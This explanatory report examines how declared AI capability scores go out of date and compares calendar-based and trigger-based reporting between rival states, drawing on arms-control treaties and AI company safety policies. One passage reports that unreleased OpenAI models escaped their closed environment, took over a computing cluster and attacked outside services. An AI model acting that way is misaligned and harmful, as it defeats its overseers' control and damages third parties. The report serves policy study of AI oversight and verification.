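# Staleness of declared AI capability scores and how often states should report them

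## What a declared AI capability score records and how it goes out of date

An AI capability score is the result an AI model gets on a specific test. Companies publish scores when they release a model, and governments check them for signs of danger, such as the ability to break into a computer network without human help. If rival governments formally reported scores to each other, each report would be a declaration, like those states make about their troops or missiles under arms-control treaties. Rival states do not appear to exchange AI scores yet. One difficulty with such declarations is that new training, tools and models can raise performance within months, so a score that was accurate on the day of the test may be misleading by the end of the year.

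A government could deal with staleness in four ways: report on fixed dates, report whenever its systems change, declare a range that expires, or declare another measure that goes out of date more slowly. Most of the relevant experience comes from arms control, company policies and domestic law, and it applies to rival states only by analogy.

### The parts of a score

Suppose that Country A sends Country B the declaration below. The countries, the model and all the figures are invented.

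| Part | Country A's entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Heron 4, with a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Scaffold | A command line on one computer; no web access, no saved notes |
| Inference budget | One attempt per task, up to 2 million tokens of text |
| Test set | 200 network-intrusion tasks, first edition |
| Date of test | 1 March 2027 |
| Result | 124 tasks solved, or 62% |
| Margin of error | 7 percentage points either way, at 95% confidence |

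The scaffold is the software around a model (tools, prompts, memory) that lets it act. The inference budget is the computation the model may use to answer, counted here in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The 62% score depends on the scaffold and budget as much as on the model.

A capability score depends on the inference budget. Suppose that Heron 4 always solves 100 of the 200 tasks, solves another 48 about half the time, and never solves the remaining 52. With one attempt at each task, it solves 124 on average, or 62%. If it gets four attempts and a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, its chance of failing each of those 48 tasks falls to about one in sixteen. It then solves about 45 of them, and its score rises to roughly 72% even though the model hasn't changed. The higher score may well be the relevant one for a break-in, since an intruder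 can often try again and knows when an attempt has worked.

The other parts also affect the score. A model that can only write text will solve fewer tasks than one with a command line, which can run a program and read the error message instead of guessing what the program would do. If the testers replace the 50 easiest tasks, of which Heron 4 solved 48, with 50 hard ones, of which it solves 10, its score drops from 62% to 43%. A different version of the model also gives a different score. Even the date can change the result if the scaffold includes web access, because a task gets easier once somebody has posted its solution.

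The usual 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* tasks is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 200, the margin is 0.067, or about 7 points, and Country A would need 800 tasks to halve it. The margin accounts for chance in which tasks were in the set and in how the model did on tasks it could have either passed or failed. It does not account for what Heron 4 would do with a better scaffold or a larger budget, so Country B would be wrong to conclude that the model cannot exceed 69%. A score shows only that a model can do at least this much under the tested conditions.

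### Four ways to go out of date

Country A's declaration can go stale if testers learn to get better performance out of Heron 4, Country A retrains Heron 4 and keeps the name, Country A builds a stronger model, or the test becomes too easy to separate a good system from a better one. Country B would naturally ask for a re-test of the declared model, but how much that helps depends on which of these has happened.

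Say that in June engineers in Country A rewrite the scaffold so that Heron 4 keeps notes and checks its work before finishing. They don't change the model itself, but it now solves 142 tasks, or 71%. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test, and they have measured such gains on real models too. A re-test will show the improvement only if the testers use the new scaffold. If they repeat the March procedure exactly, as a careful auditor might insist, they will get about 62% again and report that nothing has changed.

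In August, Country A gives Heron 4 another round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The product keeps its name, but its score rises to 78%. A re-test would show the new score only if the testers used the current copy rather than the one archived in March. The fingerprint in the declaration is a short string of characters computed from the model's files, and it changes whenever the files do. Country B could therefore use it to learn that Heron 4 had changed without seeing the model, but not whether the change mattered, because a trivial correction alters the fingerprint as much as a month of training does.

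In October Country A finishes Heron 5, which solves 91% of the tasks. Even an honest and thorough re-test of Heron 4 cannot reveal this. The old declaration is still true of Heron 4, but it no longer shows what Country A can do. This also happens with real models. A 2026 report on the automation of AI research by IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) describes the release of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as a significant jump in the cyber abilities of leading models. A score for an earlier model would not have indicated this jump.

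A state's strongest model may also be unknown to outsiders. IFP reports that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models escaped the closed environment where the company was running them, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. A declaration limited to released products would have left out these models. Any rule about stale scores must therefore specify which models it covers, and a rule that covers "the best model on the market" is much weaker than one that covers "the best model the state or its companies have".

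The test can also become too easy to measure improvement. Suppose that Country A's next two models solve 194 and 198 of the 200 tasks, or 97% and 99%. Chance alone could produce that two-point gap, yet the later model might be far better at breaking into networks harder than any in the test. Re-testing then gives Country B a correct score but little information about what the model can do. At best, both governments can learn from a score near 100% that they need a harder test, but its results will not be comparable with the earlier scores.

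A little arithmetic separates what a re-test can repair from what it cannot. By October the declared 62% falls 29 points short of the 91% that Country A's best system would score. That gap splits in two:

91 − 62 = (78 − 62) + (91 − 78) = 16 + 13

Heron 4 gained the 16 points from better elicitation and further training, and re-testing the current copy with the best available scaffold removes them from the gap. The other 13 points come from a different model and remain until Country A declares it. The sum is not valid if scores are near the test's maximum, because points there no longer track ability. The numbers are invented and don't show how large the gains are in practice, but the distinction between the two sources applies whatever their size.

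### Why a rival would want the number

Diplomats call arrangements of this kind confidence-building measures. States use them to reduce uncertainty about each other's abilities and intentions, because misjudging these has helped to cause wars that neither side wanted. The measures became popular in the Cold War, and examples include direct telephone lines for nuclear crises, invitations to observe military exercises, and the exchange of data on troop movements under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

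*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) applied this reasoning to large AI models. It reports on a workshop that OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California convened with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants' list of measures includes crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, joint exercises, and marks that show where content came from. Two other measures on the list are closer to a declared score. Developers can publish system cards, which disclose what they know about a model and its risks, and they can share datasets and evaluations, meaning the tests themselves.

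The workshop's case for measures of this type rests partly on how fast AI changes. The measures are usually voluntary and non-binding, so states can start small, revise them as AI changes, and drop them if they fail. Shoker and colleagues also point out that a model's abilities aren't fully known when its training ends, and that new ones are often found only in later testing. A developer may therefore be unsure what its model can do, and a rival government will know even less.

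A declared score would give Country B a better basis than guesswork for judging Country A's models. If Country B overestimates them, it may rush its own development or expect an attack that isn't coming. If it underestimates them, it may leave its networks badly defended. A stale score makes underestimation more likely, since performance mostly rises with time and an old score will tend to be too low. It may even do more harm than having no score, if officials in Country B plan around it and stop looking for newer evidence.

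States may not agree to declare scores. According to the same proceedings, governments are often reluctant to enter security arrangements that reveal much about their national capabilities. Shoker and colleagues argue that safety research is separate enough from performance research for rivals to cooperate on the first while keeping the second private, as companies already do when they publish safety tests. But a capability score is information about performance, which governments would rather keep private, so declaring scores would be a bigger concession than sharing safety tests.

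### Where the United States and China stand

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about declared capability scores. A Fudan University account traces their official dialogue on AI to a meeting of the two presidents in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to a first round in Geneva in May 2024. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the idea of a dialogue again in Beijing in May 2026 but did not make it formal.

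On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of going "from opaque to more transparency", as Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*. Trump and Xi then met at the White House, and both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The US promised the next exchange by November 2026, and China in November.

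These are modest commitments. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the summit overall, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted that it ended without a formal AI agreement. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Lim and Kok quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks such a mechanism could be a confidence-building measure but asks whether the two sides would use it well. They add that in 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

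A working incident channel carries messages about individual events after something has gone wrong, not capability scores. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, whom Lim and Kok also interviewed, said it would need designated contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures that help each side establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. None of that requires either government to reveal how capable its models are. Washington could go a year without reporting a serious incident to Beijing while American models doubled their scores.

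According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent told an audience in New York on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The two governments could agree on how to run a test without disclosing any results. But declared scores would be hard to compare without some agreement on scaffolds, budgets and test sets, so exchanging methods could help prepare for declarations.

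Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said a major achievement was their agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. In the Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI security risks and for lasting human control of the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither of the other accounts uses the phrase about guardrails. None of the three mentions a session of the AI dialogue or any exchange of test results. In early December it was still unclear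 whether the promised November exchange had taken place as a separate meeting or the leaders' conversation had replaced it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

IFP recommends that the two governments use the dialogue to jointly develop guidelines for managing the risk from automated AI research. This means using AI systems to develop better AI systems, which could make capabilities grow much faster than they do now. As a precedent, IFP cites the safety commitments that American and Chinese companies both signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. It also recommends that the governments start discussing which verification technologies they would use and in what settings, such as checks on each other or third-party audits. The recommendation does not include an exchange of scores, but verification matters for scores too. Without it, Country B has only Country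 A's word for the 62%, the scaffold behind it, and the claim that no Heron 5 exists.

IFP also estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones. If that is right, Beijing would learn very little about the current American frontier from an eight-month-old American score, which would roughly match what China's own models could do by then. A newer score can also mislead, and an old one may still be useful to a reader who needs only a rough minimum estimate of capability. How old and how inaccurate can a declared score become before a rival should stop relying on it?

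## Reporting on a fixed calendar

The simplest way to limit the age of a declared score is to agree on test dates in advance. Country A and Country B might each test their best system on 1 March and 1 September and send the other the result within two months. The reporting interval (the time between tests) would be six months, and the reporting lag (the time from a test until the other government receives the result) would be up to two months.

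### The case for fixed dates

With a fixed calendar, neither government has to judge which changes are significant enough to report. Country A tests whatever version of Heron 4 it has on 1 September. Its engineers rewrote the scaffold in June and retrained the model in August, and a real company would make dozens of smaller changes over the same summer. If Country A had to report only significant changes, it would have to decide which ones qualified, and it would have a reason to decide that none did.

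A missed report is also easy to notice, even without intelligence gathering. Under the Vienna Document, members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) send each other details of their armed forces and main weapon systems once a year, according to the German Federal Foreign Office (2021). A version from the early 1990s in the Luxembourg archive CVCE sets the deadline at 15 December. European Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) reports that on 16 January 2023 the head of the Russian delegation wrote to the chairman of the OSCE's security forum that Russia would not comply.

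The forum still sends reminders about overdue data. In May 2025 its Estonian chair wrote to Russia three times about data Russia had not supplied for 2024. Kravchenko (2025), a Russian delegate, replied in *Implementation of OSCE politico-military commitments* that Czechia and Ukraine had not sent Russia their calendars of military activities for the next year, and that France, Greece, Ireland, Slovakia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had sent theirs late. Each side could identify the other's missing or late returns because every return had a due date.

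But noticing a missing return doesn't make a state submit it. Kravchenko said Russia would not send data that would reach states that were themselves breaking the rules, and alleged that Russia's opponents had passed information about Russian sites to a "third party" that used it for attacks. In a separate statement, the Russian delegation to the OSCE complained that Czechia, Poland and Ukraine mark some of their returns as not for all members. States could also withhold declared AI scores in retaliation. If Country B skips its September report, Country A will probably skip the one it owes in March.

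Routine reports also cause less alarm. If Country A wrote to Country B only when its models had improved, each letter would look like an announcement or even a threat, and officials in Country B would wonder about its timing. The Vienna Document also lets a state with an unscheduled concern ask for a meeting of all members. Several states tried to use this procedure when Russian forces massed near Ukraine in April 2021 and again that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document*. Even when worded politely, such a request is close to an accusation, which a return sent every December is not.

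A scheduled report is useful even when nothing has changed. The annual forms under the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons, come with a cover sheet on which a state can mark "Nothing new to declare" (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, *BWC confidence-building measures*). If Country A's September test again gave 62%, Country B would learn that Country A had made no measured gain in six months. If reports were required only after a change, Country B would receive nothing and could not tell whether the score was unchanged or Country A had failed to report a new one.

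### What forty years of annual forms have produced

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has no formal verification, so its reporting forms are the best test of how well a fixed calendar works without inspectors. States use them to report on matters such as laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *How to submit*, the forms are due by 15 April and cover the previous calendar year, though the unit accepts late ones.

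Participation is rising from a low base. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 returns in 2023 and 113 in 2024. Membership now stands at 189, so about 60% of members filed in 2024. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the support unit's chief told delegates in August 2025 that only 67 states had met that year's deadline, up from 39 in 2020. Only 63 had filed in each of the past six years, and 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

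These figures are probably a poor guide to how the United States and China would behave. Many of the states that don't report lack staff, or their officials have no legal power to get information from other ministries, whereas a government that runs AI evaluations already has the people and the data. The quality of the returns is a more serious warning. Shearer and colleagues describe doubts about whether they are complete and accurate, as well as a shortage of analysis, and CBW Events adds that they contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit asked roughly 60 participants, mostly officials who handle these forms, whether they looked at other countries' returns. Only 7% said they did so regularly, though states would surely take more interest in a rival's cyber scores.

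The forms themselves are also out of date. States last revised them substantially in 1991, made small changes in 2011 and, according to the United Nations transcript, have not changed them since. An AI test can become too easy in far less time, so two governments would need to set dates for replacing the test as well as for running it.

They should also write the interval in months. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recounts that in August 2026, delegates to the convention had trouble with a 2011 text that asked states for certain information "at least biannually". In English, this can mean twice a year or every two years. The versions in the other five official languages all specified every two years, as the drafters had intended. The same delegates argued about whether a planned science review should report annually or only to the conference that meets every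 five years. Guthrie (2026) reports that they provisionally agreed on annual reports and a five-year compilation.

### New START's scheduled data and its daily notices

The closest precedent for six-monthly declarations between rivals is New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to limit their long-range nuclear weapons. It required each side to report its warheads, missiles and launchers within 45 days of the treaty taking effect and to update the data every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017).

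Besides exchanging figures every six months, each side had to notify the other of particular events, such as the movement of a launcher. New START's predecessor, START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, also paired six-monthly data with a duty to report within five days any event that changed the data, according to an analysis by the Federation of American Scientists. By early 2021 the two sides had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation's *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*, which works out to roughly a thousand notifications for every scheduled exchange.

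New START is therefore weaker support for a pure calendar than it first appears. Each side could check the scheduled totals against a running record, and inspectors could check both against the weapons. The treaty also provided for national technical means, mostly satellites, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* notes. Two governments that copied only the six-monthly exchange would leave out most of what kept New START's information current.

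Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. By late March the United States was withholding its six-monthly data too but still sending its other notifications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in Sputnik's *US Continues to Provide All Notifications, But Biannual Data on New START* (2023). Washington could thus respond to a breach by withholding the scheduled report without stopping all notifications. The two countries had extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, and it expired in February 2026.

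### Why six months was short enough for missiles

A missile or bomber enters the count through an event with a date. Under the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, a new nuclear bomber came under the limits when its airframe first left the building where it was assembled, and it left the count only when its owner had converted or eliminated it by an agreed procedure. Such events take months of work, and many are visible to satellites.

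Counts also change slowly. The figures below for the first two dates come from the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2021), and those for the last two come from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022).

| Date of data | US deployed warheads | Russian deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 1,457 | 1,447 |
| March 2021 | 1,357 | 1,456 |
| September 2021 | 1,389 | 1,458 |
| March 2022 | 1,515 | 1,474 |

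The largest change between two exchanges came in the last six months, when the American count rose by 126 warheads, or 9%. The Russian count never changed by much more than 1%. The American warhead count rose and fell even though the country's total number of launchers was 800 on all four dates. An old warhead count could therefore be too high or too low, but the treaty limited the true number of deployed warheads to 1,550. No treaty limits how far AI capabilities can rise above an old score, which will nearly always be too low.

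A score can also rise without any event that an outsider could see, such as an airframe leaving a building or a submarine going to sea. When Heron 4 got its new scaffold, engineers changed some files, and even they may not have known how much the change raised the score until they ran the test again.

AI capability scores also differ from the military information that states exchange under the Vienna Document. That information is due on 15 December and describes a state's forces as of 1 January, about two weeks later. A defence ministry can report ahead because it plans the size of its army. Country A can't test in December a model that it will finish in January, so a score always arrives after the date it describes.

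Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the Vienna Document as a model for rules on military AI but doubts that rival states would reveal much about their software, since this could expose its weaknesses. Miotto also sees no settled way to test whether such software works as intended, and suggests that states share information about the hardware that carries it, such as drones. Governments can count drones, so this would suit an annual calendar, but Country B would learn almost nothing from the count about how well the drones' software performs.

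### How old the newest figure gets

If the reporting interval is *T* months and the reporting lag is *L* months, a result is already *L* months old when it arrives. It remains Country B's newest figure until the next result arrives *T* months later, when it is *L* + *T* months old. Its age rises steadily in between, so the newest figure is on average *L* + *T*/2 months old. The biological weapons forms have an interval of twelve months and a lag of three and a half if the state files exactly on the deadline, so the newest figure is nine and a half months old on average and fifteen and a half at worst.

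For a measure that doubles every *d* months, the true value at the end of the cycle is larger than the declared one by a factor of

2^((*T* + *L*)/*d*)

A percentage can't keep doubling, so the formula suits open-ended measures, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. The table assumes a two-month lag. Its doubling times of seven and four months are only examples.

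| Interval | Average age | Worst age | Worst factor, doubling in 7 months | Worst factor, doubling in 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.5 months | 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 3.5 months | 5 months | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 months | 5 months | 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 12 months | 8 months | 14 months | 4.0 | 11.3 |

Some AI rules already use intervals of three or six months. With a six-month interval and a four-month doubling time, Country B could see a declared figure of 10 hours when the true figure had reached 40. With a yearly interval, the true figure could have reached 113 hours. The choice between six and twelve months therefore matters much more when progress is fast. The ambiguity of "biannual" also matters, because with a seven-month doubling time, reading it as every two years instead of twice a year would raise the worst-case ratio of the true figure to the declared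 one from 2.2 to about 13.

Testing more often does not shorten the lag between a test and the delivery of its result. If Country A tested its system every day but took two months to deliver each result, the true figure would always be about 1.2 times the declared one if it doubled every seven months, and about 1.4 times if it doubled every four. Shortening the lag is often better than shortening the interval between tests. Cutting either by a month reduces a declared score's maximum age equally, but cutting the lag reduces its average age by twice as much and requires no extra tests. Governments would presumably spend much of the lag deciding what the other side may see. They could settle that before the test by agreeing on a short form with the score, the model's fingerprint and the test conditions, and deliver a full report later.

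Declared AI capability scores would go out of date faster than declared warhead counts. A measure that doubles every seven months grows by 9%, the largest change in the New START figures above, in about 27 days. One that doubles every four months does so in about 15 days. Even with no lag, the two governments would have to test every two to four weeks to keep declared scores as close to the truth as those warhead counts were. With a two-month lag, no testing interval would be short enough.

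Progress is also less smooth than the formula assumes, because a new model can bring a large gain all at once. Suppose Country A tests on 1 March and 1 September and takes the full two months to report. Country B receives the March result, 62%, on 1 May and the September result, 78% for the retrained Heron 4, on 1 November. In October Country A finishes Heron 5, which would score 91%. For the rest of that month, Country B's newest figure is still 62%. Country B doesn't see Heron 5's score until 1 May of the following year, at least six months after Country A finished the model.

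### Upgrading just after a report

Country A did nothing wrong in that example, but a less scrupulous government could use the calendar to hide its progress for as long as possible. It could be ready to finish a stronger model in late February, delay the last training run until 2 March, and truthfully report the old model's score. With a six-month interval and a two-month lag, Country B would not learn of the new model for eight months. If Country A had finished it at a random point in the cycle, Country B would have waited five months on average. With yearly tests, the same delay would hide the model for fourteen months, compared with an average of eight for a model finished at a random point.

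The main objection to fixed dates is that a state can arrange to look less capable when they arrive, and I expect this to matter more for AI than it did for missiles. A state can't easily delay a submarine for a week to suit a reporting date, and satellites might reveal the delay if it did. But engineers can leave a better scaffold switched off on test day, or keep a model officially unfinished, since training has no obvious end comparable to an airframe leaving the factory. The rule could also require Country A to test models still in training, which would prevent the crudest version of this trick, but Country B would have to trust that it had seen them all.

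One option is for the two governments to choose test dates at random. On the first of each month they could draw lots, with a one-in-six chance of a test. They would still run about two tests a year, and because both would see the draw, a missing report would still be obvious. But Country A would no longer gain by waiting until just after a test to upgrade, because the next test would be about six months away on average whether it upgraded then or today.

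However, an upgrade that isn't timed around the tests waits about six months on average for the next test with these random dates, compared with three months with fixed six-monthly dates. Reducing the average to three months would take twice as many tests. There is also an 11% chance that a year passes without a test. The governments could set a maximum gap, but as that limit approached, Country A would again know that a test was coming.

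The other reply is to also require reports between the fixed dates, as the nuclear treaties did. Country A might have two weeks to notify Country B that it had finished Heron 5, and the next scheduled test would supply a full score. This would deal with the delay better than random dates if Country A obeyed the rule. But the two governments would then have to agree on which changes require a notice, which the fixed calendar was meant to make unnecessary.

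## Reporting when the system changes

A trigger is an event or measured change that obliges a state to test or report again. For example, a rule might require Country A to give notice when it finishes Heron 5 or when its best score rises by five points.

### News and silence

With triggers, states learn important news sooner. Under a two-week rule, Country B would know about Heron 5 by mid-November instead of the following May.

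Companies have sometimes moved faster than that. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) is a public notice dated 7 August about Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most serious level in its safety policy. A government would need longer to clear such a message, but perhaps not two months.

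A trigger rule also makes the absence of a report informative. Suppose Country A must report any rise of five points above its last declared score. If Country B is confident that Country A keeps testing, each month without a report is evidence that the best score is still within five points of the declared one. If reports are due only on fixed dates, Country B learns nothing from silence between them, which is one reason New START added notifications to its six-monthly data.

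But silence looks the same if Country A has stopped testing. Say Country B thinks there is an even chance that Country A made a reportable gain in the past six months, and puts the probability that Country A is really testing at *q*. If a country that tests always reports its gains, six months of silence should change Country B's estimate from 50% to

(1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*)

If *q* is 80%, the estimate falls to about 17%. If *q* is 20%, it falls only to 44%, so Country B learns very little. Country A could help by sending a one-line message each month to confirm that it ran the test and crossed no threshold. The two governments would then have some scheduled reporting again, but the messages would disclose almost nothing about performance.

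### Six kinds of trigger

The table lists six changes that could require a state to test or report. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they make up most of a model's files.

| Trigger | Who can observe it | How a state could miss or avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| More training computation | The developer, and roughly the operator of the data centre | Better methods raise scores without more computation; a developer can split training into smaller runs |
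| New weights | Anyone who can take a fingerprint of the copy in use | Country A shows inspectors an old copy, or never declares the new model |
| New scaffold or tool | The developer's engineers, and customers if it is in a product | Engineers make many small changes; an agent writes itself a tool during a task |
| Larger inference budget | The developer, and customers partly, through prices and waiting times | Several copies work on a task, each within the limit |
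| Wider access | Everyone, if the release is public | The developer keeps the model for internal use or releases it in small steps |
| Measured rise in score | Whoever runs the test | Country A tests rarely, tests badly, or uses a test that is too easy |

A government sees few of these changes directly because private companies build most of the models. It would need a domestic law or an agreement with its companies before it could promise to notify a rival promptly.

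Training computation is the easiest trigger to write into a rule, because developers already count it and two governments could agree on the multiple that requires a new test. But Heron 4 gained nine points in June from a new scaffold, without any training. That change would not have triggered a rule set at, say, a fourfold increase in computation, and the August retraining probably wouldn't have either.

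A trigger based on the fingerprint has the opposite fault, because even trivial corrections set it off. The two governments could require Country A to run a quick test whenever the fingerprint changes, and to report only if the score has risen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from an industry body, describes similar screening inside companies. Developers use inexpensive automated tests to compare a new model with one they have already assessed, and look more closely if the new model might be more dangerous.

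Public release is the only event on the list that Country B can reliably notice without help, but it may come late or never. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff were already using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering work.

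A measured rise in score comes closest to what Country B wants to know, but the reporting threshold has to be well above the rises that chance alone tends to produce. If Country A re-ran the test on the same 200 tasks with an unchanged Heron 4, the score would rise by chance from 62% to at least 64% about one time in six. With a two-point threshold and monthly tests, Country A would have an 87% chance of sending at least one false report in a year. A five-point threshold cuts that to about 3%.

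The governments must also specify the score from which a rise is measured. Heron 4 went from 62% to 71% in June and to 78% in August. If Country A compared each result with the previous test, a ten-point threshold would miss both gains. If it compared them with the last declared score of 62%, it would have to report the August result, which is 16 points higher. Even this comparison stops working near the top of the scale, since a model that has scored 97% cannot gain five more points.

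Some new abilities may not raise the score. The Frontier Model Forum says that extended reasoning and computer use, for example, may need separate assessment even if the model does worse on older tests. A rule that relied on one test would need a second trigger for new kinds of ability, and somebody would have to judge what counted as new.

### The rules that AI developers already have

Several AI companies have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and to test again when the models change, and some laws require companies to report. These promises and laws are only an analogy for reporting between rival states, but they are the best evidence of how people write rules for when to retest an AI system or report on it.

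Twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR, found that all but those of Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA dealt with the timing or frequency of tests. In the passages on timing that the review quotes, only Anthropic, Microsoft and Naver gave a number of months. Microsoft promised a quick assessment of each covered model at least every six months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aimed to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. Amazon promised to re-test a deployed model before any major update that could meaningfully improve it.

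The three best-known developers once used numerical triggers for testing, based on effective compute. This is training computation adjusted for better methods, so a company that trains twice as efficiently counts as using twice as much. OpenAI (2023) planned to test whenever effective compute more than doubled. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase, or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic measured these improvements in months because it had no way to measure their effect.

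Anthropic's limit was originally three months. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days late, after its teams spent extra time on elicitation. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Two governments that agreed to test every month could also end up with late or rushed tests.

All three companies have since dropped these multiples. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, combines regular reporting with triggers. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. With a six-month interval and a one-month lag, the newest report would be at most seven months out of date.

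Between Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. For a model in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from misalignment (the model pursuing goals its developers did not intend). The deadline depends on how quickly Anthropic makes that determination. A jump in hacking ability would not by itself trigger the rule for internal models, although a rival government might care most about that ability.

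Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), only events trigger assessments. Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model. After each round of post-training, it checks whether the new version has "meaningful new capabilities" or performs materially better. It must repeat the full assessment before releasing that version only if it finds such a gain and believes the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. The previous version of the framework, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, had a broader trigger because the gain alone was enough to require a full assessment.

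The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires updates both after certain changes and on a regular schedule. Signatories run light tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date, a level of training or inference computation, or a change in who can use the model. They must also update their report to the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe something has "materially undermined" their case for accepting the risks. For their most capable models on the market, they must send an update "at least every six months".

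Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company applies the Code, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. A regulator can reasonably accept the exception for upcoming releases, but it would be risky between rival states, because Country A could avoid reporting by repeatedly announcing a release and then postponing it.

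That framework covers legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says that its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the older policy, the company also assesses agents that it uses only internally if they represent a substantial increase in capability. An agent consists of a model and its scaffold, so a new scaffold could trigger an assessment even if the weights stayed the same.

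California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The clause doesn't quantify "substantially", and it's unclear whether a new scaffold around the same weights would count as a modification. Internal use involves no release that could trigger reporting, so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

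Nearly all these triggers depend on the company's own judgement of what is significant, material or substantial. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve company policies that existed at the time on 65 criteria. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. They found that phrases such as "as appropriate" often qualified important commitments, and that vague wording made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

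A regulator can ask a company how it reached its judgement. Country B would have no such power over Country A, so rival states would have a greater need for a numerical threshold. The companies' experience suggests that a good threshold is hard to find. When Anthropic reviewed its first policy in 2024, it conceded that its methods could not support confident predictions about the sixfold safety margin it had set.

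### A new scaffold around an unchanged model

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) describes a gap in rules of this kind. Companies already test with good scaffolds, but they mostly retest because of something that happened in training. If engineers rewrite the scaffold between assessments without changing the weights, nothing prompts a new test.

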